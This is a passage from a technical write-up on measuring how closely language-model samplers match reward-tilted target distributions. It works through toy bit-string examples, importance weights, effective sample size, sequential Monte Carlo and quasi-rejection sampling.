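At each step, the imperfect sampler $q$ multiplies the base model's probability for each bit by the factor for that bit's immediate reward, ignoring later rewards, and then rescales. The first bit earns nothing by itself, so $q$ picks 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 1, it writes another 1 with probability 4/5.

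| String | $54\,p_0$ | Reward | $54\,p_0e^{r/\beta}$ | Target $\sigma$ | Sampler $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.054 | 0.148 |
| 0001 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.027 | 0.074 |
| 0010 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 0011 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.054 | 0.089 |
| 0100 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 0101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 0110 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 0111 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
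| 1000 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.027 | 0.044 |
| 1001 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 1010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 1011 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 1100 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.054 | 0.053 |
| 1101 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 1110 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| 1111 | 8 | 3 | 64 | 0.432 | 0.256 |

The scores in the fourth column add up to 148, and each target probability is the score divided by 148. Summing over the rows gives

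$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\sigma)\approx0.158,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,q)\approx0.141,\qquad \mathrm{TV}(q,\sigma)\approx0.224.$$

This sampler is over-dispersed. It gives 1111 too little probability and 0000 almost three times its target probability, and its mean reward is 1.33, compared with the target's 1.92. Because it gives every string a reasonable probability, its forward KL is no larger than its reverse KL.

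The exact next-token probabilities explain the error. A correct sampler starts with 1 about 70% of the time (103/148), because a string that starts with 1 has more chances to earn reward later. It then follows a 1 with another 1 with probability 0.893, 0.870 and 0.800 at the second, third and fourth positions. The one-token-ahead sampler uses 0.800 at all three positions, which is correct only at the last, where no future reward remains.

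Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the target is always a position-dependent Markov chain, and that its transition probabilities converge far from the end of a long text. Here the probability of following a 1 with a 1 would converge to about 0.906. A policy that conditions only on the previous token, and not on position, therefore can't match the target exactly, even though the base model doesn't depend on position.

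### The noise floor

These distances have no sampling error, because we know $q(y)$ for all sixteen strings. They can also be computed exactly for a fine-tuned policy on a small task. If there are too many texts to list, a tester who knows $Z$ and can compute $q(y)$ can instead average $\log q(y)-\log\sigma(y)$ over the sampler's outputs. Every term is zero for a perfect sampler.

Samplers that can't score their own outputs, such as sequential Monte Carlo, leave the tester to count how often each text appears. Let $\hat q$ be the observed frequencies in $N$ independent draws. Random fluctuation keeps $\hat q$ away from $\sigma$ even if the sampler is perfect, and the distance this produces is the *noise floor*. If the target covers $K$ texts and $N$ is large enough for each of them to appear several times, the average floors for a perfect sampler are approximately

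$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,\|\,\sigma)\approx\frac{K-1}{2N},\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat q,\sigma)\approx\sum_y\sqrt{\frac{\sigma(y)(1-\sigma(y))}{2\pi N}}.$$

The table shows the floors for 10,000 draws from a perfect sampler whose target is uniform over binary strings.

| String length | Possible texts | KL floor (nats) | Total variation floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.00075 | 0.015 |
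| 10 | 1,024 | 0.052 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4.7 | 0.99 |

The approximations above no longer hold at length 20, so the last row is calculated directly. Nearly all of the 10,000 draws are different, but they cover only about 1% of the strings, so even an exact sampler appears to miss 99% of its target. The other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,\hat q)$, is worse because a single unseen string makes it infinite. In the sixteen-string example, each of the two rarest strings has about a 51% chance of not appearing in 100 exact samples.

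We can calibrate a count-based distance by simulating a perfect sampler. We draw $N$ exact samples with the recursion, compute the same distance as for the sampler under test, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. If the tested sampler's distance lies above 95% of the simulated ones, chance is unlikely to explain it. For the sixteen strings and $N=1000$, the simulated KL would average about 0.0075 nats and exceed 0.0125 only 5% of the time. The one-token-ahead sampler, at 0.158, would be far above this. A sampler with a true reverse KL of 0.001 would usually pass, so a pass only bounds the error. The test also requires independent draws. Particles from one run of sequential Monte Carlo share ancestors and repeat each other more than independent draws would, so it is safer to take one text from each run.

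Grouping the texts lowers the floor, because $K$ becomes the number of groups. A test on the number of 1s in strings of length 20 has only 21 groups and needs few samples, but it can't detect errors among strings with the same count.

A well-known early experiment appears to have reached this floor. In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, for a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. The original model's KL divergence from the uniform target was 3.37 nats, so it had the same entropy as a uniform choice among about 3.5 integers. After fine-tuning with a GFlowNet objective, the divergence was $9.75\times10^{-5}$.

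Hu and colleagues plotted 512,000 generated integers. With that many draws, even a perfect sampler would show an average divergence of $100/(2\times512{,}000)\approx9.8\times10^{-5}$ over 101 integers, or $9.7\times10^{-5}$ over 100. Hu and colleagues don't say whether they computed the reported divergence from those draws. If they did, the trained model is indistinguishable from a perfect sampler, and the reported value reflects the sample size.

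Hu and colleagues compared this with PPO, which learned to return valid integers but left their distribution highly skewed. They explain that when all valid integers receive the same reward, the expected gradient among them is zero. The two methods also had different targets. The GFlowNet was trained to match the uniform density directly, while a reward-tilted target with equal rewards keeps the base model's skew, so a skewed output can be correct for that target. Hu and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning would also have worked on this task, because samples from the uniform target were available.

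### Bit strings from the GFlowNet literature

GFlowNet researchers often test on binary strings. In the original version of the task, the designer joins a few short words at random to make a list of chosen strings, then gives every string the reward $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its distance to the nearest chosen one. Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, object that this reward is less structured than it seems. If the words are 01 and 10 and the chosen strings are 010101, 101010 and 100110, then 011001 is made of the same words but gets a reward of only $e^{-2}\approx0.14$.

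In their own version, 0 is an opening bracket and 1 is a closing one, and the task is to find complete strings with balanced brackets. There are $\frac{1}{N+1}\binom{2N}{N}$ such strings of length $2N$ (a Catalan number), which is 1,430 at length 16 and about 1.3 trillion at length 48. The tester can therefore compute the total target probability of balanced strings without listing them, and compare it with the fraction of the sampler's outputs that are balanced.

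A GFlowNet trained only on its own samples was off by 0.92 in this total at length 16, by 0.01 at length 24 and by 0.99 at length 48. Malek and colleagues' method adds a second network that searches for strings on which the first still has a high training loss, and its error was at most 0.05 at every length. This check measures only the total, so if balanced strings hold nearly all the target's probability, a sampler that always returns the same balanced string will pass. Malek and colleagues also counted distinct valid strings, which would reveal that failure but would not show whether strings were sampled in the wrong proportions.

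They use an even smaller example to show how a sampler misses a mode. In a chain of 100 states, the sampler either stops or moves on at each state. The first and last states have reward 101, the other 98 have reward 1, and the sampler should stop at each state with probability proportional to its reward. The rewards add up to 300, so a correct sampler stops at the first state with probability $101/300\approx0.337$. An untrained policy that moves on with probability one half at each state almost never reaches the last one. In their run, a policy trained only on its own samples first reached the last state after about 190,000 attempts.

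A sampler that never reaches the last state but is otherwise correct stops at the first state with probability $101/199\approx0.508$. Its reverse KL is $\ln(300/199)\approx0.41$ nats and its forward KL is infinite. Comparing this stopping probability with the target's exact value is a quick test for the missing mode that needs no samples from it.

When enumeration is impossible, GFlowNet developers often use a reference set of objects. Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowState*, a tool for inspecting GFlowNet training, describe the usual summary as the correlation between the log-probability of sampling each object and its log-reward. A high correlation is a weaker result than a small distance between the sampler's distribution and the target. If $\log q$ rises by only half a unit per unit of log-reward, the correlation is still perfect, but the sampler is badly over-dispersed.

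### Models that err in both directions

The sixteen-string sampler was over-dispersed by design. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that trained models can be either over-dispersed or mode-collapsed. They built artificial languages in which a fixed formula gives the exact probability of every next token from the previous 16, and trained small GPT-style transformers on text from them. The experiment has no reward, so the target is the language's own distribution.

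Their measure is the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent draws are the same:

$$C(p)=\sum_a p(a)^2,\qquad R=\frac{C(q)}{C(p)}.$$

An $R$ above 1 means the model repeats itself more than the target does, which they call mode collapse, and an $R$ below 1 means over-dispersion. In the sixteen-string example $C(\sigma)\approx0.223$ and $C(q)\approx0.125$, so $R\approx0.56$.

Averaged over many training runs, the collision probability of the fitted model $\hat q$ splits exactly into four terms:

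$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat q)]=C(p)+\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_a\mathrm{Var}(\hat q(a))}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_a b(a)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{2\textstyle\sum_a p(a)\,b(a)}_{\text{alignment}},\qquad b=\mathbb{E}[\hat q]-p.$$

The variance and squared bias can only increase collapse. In the earlier example, a noisy update turns a 50–50 split into 60–40, which raises the collision probability from 0.50 to 0.52. The alignment term can have either sign, and is negative when the average model gives too little probability to the tokens most likely under the target.

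To estimate these terms, Skobelev and colleagues trained 100 models at each of 100 dataset sizes for each of two languages. The first language had 1,024 tokens, and its models started from random weights. Before training, they were far too diverse, with an average $R$ of 0.24. They were still too diverse after training on the smallest dataset, 32,000 sequences, but $R$ was above 1 at most larger sizes. The second language had 50,000 tokens, and the researchers first trained its models to concentrate on 32 common ones. The average $R$ for these models started at 5.2 and was still 4.5 after fine-tuning on 500 sequences. Almost all of that excess came from variance between runs.

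The two set-ups also differ in model size and language, so the contrast can't be attributed to the starting point alone. But within the first set-up, only the amount of data changed, and the error went from over-dispersion to collapse. A tester who looks only for collapse would miss the over-dispersion.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that $|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$. A model with a small forward KL therefore has diversity close to the target's. But a model can match the target's diversity, or its entropy, and still have a large forward KL.

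Their first language would be hard to use for testing reward-tilted samplers. The formula gives the base model's next-token probabilities, but the backward recursion would need a value for each of the $1024^{16}\approx10^{48}$ contexts of 16 tokens. A test of tilting needs a language with a much shorter memory, or other structure that keeps the number of states small.

### Locating the error

A single KL value doesn't say where a sampler goes wrong. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues split the forward KL over the states of an automaton. They require that each prefix leads to exactly one state. Let $v(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state $s$ in a text from the target, and let $D(s)$ be the KL divergence between the target's next-token distribution in that state and the sampler's, averaged over the prefixes that lead there. Then

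$$\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,q)=\sum_s v(s)\,D(s).$$

They also give versions for single transitions and single symbols. Their target is the automaton, with no reward. The backward recursion turns a tilted target into a chain of the same type, with position as part of the state, so the split also works for tilted targets.

In the sixteen-string example, the forward KL of 0.141 divides into 0.079 for the first bit, 0.042 for the second, 0.020 for the third and zero for the fourth. More than half the error comes from the first bit, where the sampler ignores all future reward. In the two-mode example, if the first token decides which kind of complaint follows, all 6.2 nats come from that token.

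The split also reveals errors that barely change the total. If the target visits a state once in a thousand texts, an error of 3 nats there adds only 0.003 nats to the total. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues therefore evaluate the relevant states separately. In one test, an automaton produced either a run of a's or strings with an odd number of b's, a pattern that transformers find hard. As the number of such strings in the training data grew, the transformer's divergence in the state that tracks an odd count levelled off, while that of an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, fell to about a tenth of the transformer's.

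Their main finding is that comparing different tasks can give a misleading picture of how rarity affects error. They generated 952 random automata with 50 states each and trained models on strings from them. When they let the frequency of a symbol vary naturally from one automaton to the next, the error on that symbol rose with frequency up to about 250 occurrences and then fell. When they used their exact sampler to fix the number of occurrences, the error fell as the count grew. The two results differed because the automata that rarely produced the symbol happened to be easier to learn. A tester who wants to know whether a sampler neglects rare modes should therefore make one mode rarer within a fixed task.

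### What carries over to long natural text

Small tasks are most useful for finding mistakes. If a method should be exact given enough computation, its distance from the target on sixteen strings should fall to the noise floor, and a distance that stays above it points to a bug or a flaw in the method. Researchers can also introduce an error of known size and check whether a diagnostic that needs less computation detects it. Passing a small task is weaker evidence that a method will work on long text, because a small policy may represent its target exactly and its training may cover every mode many times, and neither is likely for a large model.

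Models also seem to err in both directions outside artificial languages. Skobelev and colleagues tested four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on questions from three social surveys, where the target was the distribution of human answers. Before fine-tuning, the median $R$ was between 1.61 and 2.92 for three of the models and between 0.99 and 1.10 for the fourth. On programming problems, where similarity between programs replaced exact repetition, the two Qwen models were too diverse (0.74 and 0.84) and the two Gemma models were not diverse enough (1.04 and 1.64). The programming comparison covers only outputs that were valid Python (13.5% of outputs for one Qwen model), and the models used different default settings.

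With enough human answers to train on, all four models reached a median $R$ close to 1 on every survey. The median total variation distance from the human answers was still 0.06 to 0.11, but part of this may be noise in the human data. With 60 respondents and four equally popular options, even a perfect model would show a distance of about 0.09. When the researchers included groups with as few as five respondents not used for training or validation, the median distance rose to between 0.19 and 0.28. The greater noise in smaller groups would produce such a rise.

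The surveys also allow enumeration with a real language model. Each answer comes from a short list of options, so one pass through the model gives the exact probabilities among them. Adding a reward to each option would give an exact tilted target. However, this task would test a sampler on only a single choice, while most of the difficulty of sampling long text comes from choices whose reward arrives hundreds of tokens later.

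Exact distances are also harder to interpret on long text, because KL accumulates over tokens. Even an average forward KL of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. Skobelev and colleagues point out that their bound on diversity is uninformative once the total exceeds one nat, which happens after 100 tokens at that rate. They don't estimate the total for their own programs, some of which are hundreds of tokens long.

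## Importance weights and effective sample size

If a sampler can score its outputs, a tester can compute the *importance weight* of any single text, even when the whole target is out of reach:

$$w(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,\phi(y)}{q(y)}=Z\,\frac{\sigma(y)}{q(y)}.$$

If the sampler is correct, every text has the same weight, $Z$, so any difference between two weights proves that the sampler is wrong. Equal weights are much weaker evidence that it is correct, as the two-mode example showed.

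### Estimating Z and counting effective samples

Averaging the weight over the sampler's distribution cancels $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w]=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p_0(y)\phi(y)}{q(y)}=Z.$$

The mean weight of $N$ draws, $\hat Z=\frac1N\sum_i w(y_i)$, is therefore an unbiased estimate of $Z$, as long as $q$ is positive wherever the target is. Its precision depends on the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\sigma\|q)=\sum_y\frac{(\sigma(y)-q(y))^2}{q(y)}=\sum_y\frac{\sigma(y)^2}{q(y)}-1=\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]}{Z^2}-1.$$

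The standard error of $\hat Z$, as a fraction of $Z$, is $\sqrt{\chi^2/N}$.

The same weights can correct other averages. To estimate the target's mean of some quantity $f$, we compute $\sum_i\tilde w_i f(y_i)$, where $\tilde w_i=w_i/\sum_j w_j$. If we treat the weights as fixed and the values $f(y_i)$ as independent with variance $v$, this estimate has variance $v\sum_i\tilde w_i^2$. A plain average of $n$ samples has variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

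$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_i\tilde w_i^2}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It equals $N$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Dividing by $N$ and letting $N$ grow turns the sums into averages over $q$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{N}\;\to\;\frac{(\mathbb{E}_q[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]}=\frac{1}{1+\chi^2(\sigma\|q)}.$$

For the one-token-ahead sampler in the sixteen-string example, a string with $k$ ones among its first three bits has weight $(5/3)^k$, so the weights run from 1 to about 4.6. Here $\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]\approx9.57$ and $Z^2\approx7.51$, which gives a population ESS fraction of 0.785, so a thousand draws from this sampler are equivalent to about 785 equally weighted draws.

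A high population fraction would be good evidence of coverage. Jensen's inequality gives $\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\|q)\le\log(1+\chi^2)$, so at a fraction of 0.785 the forward KL is at most 0.242 nats (the true value is 0.141). However, the tester has to estimate the fraction from the sampler's own draws.

### The two-mode example

In the two-mode example, a broken-product complaint has a weight of about $0.5Z$, and a wrong-size complaint, which the sampler returns once in a million draws, has a weight of $500{,}000Z$. Hence

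$$1+\chi^2=\frac{0.25}{0.999999}+\frac{0.25}{0.000001}\approx250{,}000,$$

and the population ESS fraction is about 4 in a million. But 99.9% of batches of 1,000 draws contain only broken-product complaints. All their weights are equal, so the reported ESS is 1,000 and $\hat Z$ is half the true $Z$.

In the remaining 0.1% of batches, a wrong-size complaint almost always appears exactly once. The reported ESS drops to about 1, and $\hat Z$ jumps to about $500Z$. These rare overestimates balance the frequent underestimates, so $\hat Z$ is unbiased even though it is nearly always about half of $Z$.

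More draws help only once there are enough to reach the missing mode. A million draws have a 37% chance of including no wrong-size complaint, which gives a reported ESS of a million, and a 37% chance of including exactly one, which gives a reported ESS of 4.

### What the formula leaves out

ESS is meant to be the number of exact target samples that would estimate an average as precisely as the $N$ weighted draws do. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2022) trace how the standard formula is derived from this definition. They find that the derivation relies on so many assumptions and approximations that they doubt the formula is even a reasonable approximation of the ESS.

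The correct effective sample size (ESS) depends on the quantity we average, but the formula uses only the weights. In the two-mode example, the typical batch gives the correct mean reward but estimates the share of wrong-size complaints as zero instead of one half. The ESS is 1,000 for both estimates.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it never gives an ESS above $N$. Suppose a kind of text has a target probability of 0.001, and a sampler returns it half the time but is otherwise correct. The formula gives an ESS of about 500 for 1,000 draws. But those draws are about as good as 250,000 exact target samples for estimating how common that kind of text is, since exact samples would rarely include it.

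### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, base their answer on the forward KL instead of the variance of the weights. Let $L=\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\|q)$ and $\rho(y)=\sigma(y)/q(y)$. With $N=e^{L+t}$ draws and $t\ge0$, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat Z}{Z}-1\right|\le e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{P_\sigma\big(\log\rho>L+t/2\big)}.$$

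With only $N=e^{L-t}$ draws, and for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(\hat Z\ge(1-\delta)Z\big)\le e^{-t/2}+\frac{P_\sigma\big(\log\rho\le L-t/2\big)}{1-\delta}.$$

$L$ is the average of $\log\rho$ over the target. If $\log\rho$ is usually close to that average, both probabilities on the right are small for moderate $t$. About $e^L$ draws are then necessary and sufficient, up to a factor that depends on how much $\log\rho$ varies.

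This condition is plausible for a long text with many small, roughly independent errors, because the spread of their sum grows more slowly than its mean. For example, a forward KL of 25 nats over a long text requires roughly $e^{25}\approx7\times10^{10}$ draws. If $\log\rho$ is normally distributed, the ESS formula gives a population fraction of $e^{-2L}$, which suggests an even larger requirement of $e^{50}$ draws.

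The condition fails in the two-mode example. Under the target, $\log\rho$ is $-0.69$ half the time and $13.1$ the other half, so it is never near its mean of 6.2. The rule of thumb gives $e^{6.2}\approx500$ draws, but as we saw, the estimate from even 1,000 draws is half of $Z$ in 99.9% of batches.

The theorem still holds, but its bounds are too loose to be much use here. The chance that $\log\rho$ exceeds $L+t/2$ stays at one half until $t$ reaches 13.8, so the bound on the relative error stays above 1.4. It becomes useful only at about 500 million draws, where it guarantees an average error of about 3%. The lower bound is also loose. For batches of up to 500 draws, it allows a chance of more than 55% that $\hat Z$ reaches 90% of $Z$, when the real chance is at most 0.05%. To check the theorem's condition, a tester would need to know the distribution of $\log\rho$ under the target, which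 requires target samples.

### The tail of the weights

In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights, about 95 out of 1,000, to look for signs that larger ones have yet to be sampled. The distribution's shape parameter $k$ describes how heavy the tail is. Moments of order $1/k$ and above are infinite, so the variance is finite only if $k<1/2$. They replace the largest weights with values from the fitted curve, which makes the estimates more stable, and use the fitted shape, $\hat k$, as a diagnostic.

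Their guideline is that reliable estimates need about $10^{1/(1-k)}$ draws, which is 100 draws at $k=0.5$, about 2,200 at 0.7 and 100,000 at 0.8. For 1,000 draws, the largest acceptable $\hat k$ is about 0.67. The $\hat k$ diagnostic is more informative than ESS alone when a few large weights suggest a long tail.

The method extrapolates from the weights in the sample, so it can detect a problem only if those weights show some sign of it. The typical batch in the two-mode example has 1,000 equal weights and no tail to fit. In a more realistic version, the weights would vary a little among the broken-product complaints, and $\hat k$ would describe that variation, so it could easily be low. A high $\hat k$ is good evidence that the weighted estimates are unreliable, but a low one is reassuring only about the part of the target that the sampler visits.

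### Averaging over target samples instead

The diagnostics so far average over the sampler's outputs. Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond ELBOs*, call such criteria *reverse* and pair them with *forward* versions, which average over exact samples from the target:

$$\mathrm{ESS}_r=\frac{(\mathbb{E}_q[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]},\qquad Z_f=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_\sigma[w^{-1}]},\qquad \mathrm{ESS}_f=\frac{Z_f}{\mathbb{E}_\sigma[w]}.$$

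If $q$ and $\sigma$ are positive on the same texts, the two population ESS fractions are equal, because $\mathbb{E}_\sigma[w]=Z(1+\chi^2)$ and $\mathbb{E}_\sigma[w^{-1}]=1/Z$. Their estimates from finite samples can differ greatly. The table gives typical results for the two faulty samplers from the first section, using 1,000 sampler draws for the reverse criteria and 1,000 exact target samples for the forward ones.

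| Quantity | Sampler that drops a mode | Sampler that is half word salad |
|---|---|---|
| True ESS fraction | 0.000004 | 0.5 |
| Reverse ESS fraction | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reverse estimate of $Z$ | half of $Z$ | correct |
| Forward ESS fraction | 0.000004 | 1 |
| Forward estimate of $Z$ | correct | twice $Z$ |

The reverse ESS detects the word salad but misses the lost mode. The forward ESS detects the lost mode but misses the word salad, because target samples almost never contain it. Finding the lost mode takes few exact target samples, since the chance that ten of them are all broken-product complaints is only 1 in 1,024. Reweighted draws from the sampler cannot replace these exact samples, because they include no wrong-size complaints.

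The average log weight also comes in both versions. Over sampler draws, it is a lower bound on $\log Z$, called the ELBO. Over exact target samples, it is an upper bound, called the EUBO. Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy, two general measures of the distance between distributions, also require target samples. Computing the error of the reverse $Z$ estimate requires the true value of $Z$. Only the reverse ESS and the ELBO require neither target samples nor the true $Z$, so people can use them on real tasks.

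Blessing and colleagues compared a dozen sampling methods on targets with continuous variables, several with known answers. One target was an equal mixture of 40 Gaussian distributions in 50 dimensions, with a true $\log Z$ of 0. The simplest method, which fits a single Gaussian, had an ELBO of $-3.690$. This nearly equals $\ln(1/40)=-3.689$, the ELBO of a sampler that reproduces exactly one of the 40 components and so gives every output a weight of $1/40$. Such even weights imply a reverse ESS close to 100%, even though the sampler misses 39 of the 40 modes.

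This single Gaussian would rank ahead of all six diffusion-based samplers by ELBO (theirs ranged from $-13$ to $-185$), but a score based on known modes showed that only the Gaussian had collapsed. Its forward estimate of $\log Z$ was off by only 0.19, as expected from the table above for a sampler that drops modes. Comparing this estimate with the reverse estimate, which was off by 3.66, reveals the collapse.

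Forward criteria are less reliable when the tester can't compute $q(y)$. Samplers that build their output in several random steps have weights defined over the whole path, which makes the EUBO looser. On a target made from pictures of clothing, two methods with clear mode collapse had EUBOs of 595 and 939, lower and so apparently better than those of most methods with wider coverage. Blessing and colleagues therefore caution against comparing EUBOs across different types of sampler. Sequential Monte Carlo on text also has weights defined over paths, so the same caution applies.

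Collapse with a high ESS also occurs on targets that were not designed to cause it. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (von Klitzing, Blessing and colleagues, 2025) trains neural networks to sample the shapes of small protein fragments. It measures the total variation distance between each network's histogram of backbone angles and one from a physical simulation. The table shows results for three of the paper's training methods on two molecules.

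| Training | ESS, alanine tetrapeptide | Angle error | ESS, ELIL tetrapeptide | Angle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 75% | 0.029 | 1.3% | 0.261 |
| Forward KL, on simulation samples | 45% | 0.015 | 5.9% | 0.016 |
| Their method | 69% | 0.014 | 26% | 0.031 |

On the first molecule, reverse KL had the highest ESS and about twice the angle error of the other two. On the second, larger molecule, it had the lowest ESS and by far the largest error. ESS is therefore sometimes low when a sampler collapses, but not reliably enough to test for collapse. Von Klitzing and colleagues make the same point, and do not treat the ESS of their reverse-KL networks as comparable with that of the rest.

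### Sequential Monte Carlo and lost ancestors

Sequential Monte Carlo uses ESS during generation to decide when to copy and drop partial texts. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. Its target is proportional to $p_0(y)^\alpha$, the base model's probability raised to a power above 1. In our notation, the reward is $\log p_0(y)$ and $\beta=1/(\alpha-1)$, so the paper's setting of $\alpha=4$ corresponds to $\beta=1/3$. The algorithm starts with $N=64$ empty texts of weight 1 and proceeds as follows.

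1. It extends every text by one token drawn from a proposal $g$, which may depend only on the text so far.
2. It multiplies each text's weight by $p_0(\text{token})^\alpha/g(\text{token})$, where both probabilities are conditional on the text so far. A finished text keeps its weight.
3. Every 64 tokens it computes the ESS. If this is below 32, it *resamples*: it draws 64 texts from the current ones in proportion to their weights, so heavy texts get several copies and light ones tend to disappear. It then resets every weight to 1.
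4. At the end it returns one text, chosen with probability proportional to the final weights.

Azizi and colleagues prove that the best such proposal is the base model at temperature $1/\alpha$, which makes each token's probability proportional to $p_0(\text{token})^\alpha$. The factor in step 2 then becomes $\sum_v p_0(v)^\alpha$, summed over all possible next tokens $v$, which depends on the text so far but not on which token the algorithm drew. At $\alpha=4$, the factor is 0.656 if the base model splits its probability 90–10 between two tokens, and 0.125 if it splits it 50–50. One 50–50 step therefore leaves a text with about a fifth of the weight it would have after a 90–10 step. Over hundreds of tokens, these differences build up until a few texts hold most of the weight.

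To slow this down, Power-SMC raises the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, correcting the weights at each change so that the final target stays the same. On a set of maths problems, the average ESS at the first check was 14.5 out of 64 without the ramp, 27.5 with it, and 48 with a ramp of 400 tokens. With the 400-token ramp, the exponent is only about 1.5 at the first check, so the ESS of 48 measures the fit to a much flatter intermediate target and doesn't show that this ramp matches the final target best.

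Resampling makes ESS even harder to interpret. Suppose four partial texts have normalised weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their ESS is $1/0.52\approx1.9$, so the algorithm resamples and might keep three copies of the first text and one of the second. It then resets the weights to be equal, which brings the ESS back up to 4 even though the batch now contains only two distinct texts. If the third or fourth text was the only one heading towards a certain mode, the run can now reach that mode only if one of the remaining texts later changes direction.

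The copies then diverge as the algorithm adds tokens, so the finished texts may all differ even if they share the same opening. Counting distinct outputs therefore doesn't reveal the loss either. Azizi and colleagues recorded how many distinct parents survived each resampling, for several ESS thresholds. The threshold is a fraction of the 64 texts, and the last two columns are averages.

| Threshold | Resamplings per run | ESS just before | Distinct parents |
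|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 10.7 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 18.3 | 13 |
| 0.75 | 12.0 | 24.9 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 19.5 | 45.0 | 22 |

A higher threshold looks better on both measures, but it also triggers resampling more often, and each resampling removes some of the remaining family lines. If every surviving parent leaves the same number of copies, a rough calculation traces the 64 final texts back to only about four of the partial texts present at the first resampling, for all four thresholds. Unequal numbers of copies would leave fewer ancestors. The ESS just before resampling, by contrast, varies more than fourfold across the four thresholds.

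A more useful log records the ESS immediately before each resampling, the number of distinct parents, and the ancestor of each final text at the first resampling. It should also include the mean weight before every reset, because the product of these means and the final mean weight estimates $Z$. Power-SMC as published doesn't store these means. Repeating the whole run shows how much the estimate of $\log Z$ varies and whether different runs end in different modes.

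These diagnostics can't detect a mode whose openings the proposal almost never generates. If only one opening in a million leads to wrong-size complaints, a run with 64 texts will almost certainly contain no such complaints. Its weights can still stay even, it may never need to resample, and all 64 ancestors can survive.

### Quasi-rejection sampling

Quasi-rejection sampling (QRS), the method from Eikema and colleagues that draws from a clipped version of the target, estimates its own distance from the target. It needs a proposal $a(y)$ whose probabilities we can compute and a threshold $c$ (they call it $\beta$). It draws a text from $a$ and accepts it with probability

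$$\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{p_0(y)\phi(y)}{c\,a(y)}\right).$$

The accepted texts have the distribution

$$q_c(y)=\frac{\min\big(p_0(y)\phi(y),\;c\,a(y)\big)}{Z_c},$$

where $Z_c$ is the sum of the numerator over all texts. The acceptance rate is $Z_c/c$. If $c$ is at least as large as every weight $p_0\phi/a$, nothing gets clipped and the method is ordinary rejection sampling. A smaller $c$ accepts more texts but gives too little probability to those with weights above $c$.

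Let $A_c$ be the set of texts with weights no larger than $c$. The main theorem is

$$\mathrm{TV}(\sigma,q_c)\le1-\sigma(A_c).$$

Clipping can only reduce the total, so $Z_c\le Z$. For a text in $A_c$, this gives $q_c(y)=p_0(y)\phi(y)/Z_c\ge\sigma(y)$, so only texts outside $A_c$ can have too little probability. The total variation distance equals their total shortfall, which can't exceed their total target probability.

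Eikema and colleagues estimate everything in the theorem by importance sampling from the proposal. With $w_i$ now denoting $p_0(y_i)\phi(y_i)/a(y_i)$ for $N$ draws from $a$,

$$\hat Z=\frac1N\sum_i w_i,\qquad \hat Z_c=\frac1N\sum_i\min(w_i,c),$$

$$\hat\sigma(A_c)=\frac{\sum_{w_i\le c}w_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{TV}}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\left|\frac{w_i}{\hat Z}-\frac{\min(w_i,c)}{\hat Z_c}\right|.$$

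One set of draws is enough to estimate the whole trade-off between accuracy and acceptance rate. In the simplest test of QRS, the target was a Poisson distribution with mean 11 and the proposal was a Poisson distribution with mean 10. Exact rejection sampling is impossible here because the ratio of target to proposal probabilities has no upper limit. At an acceptance rate of 25%, QRS still came within a total variation distance of 0.0001 of the target.

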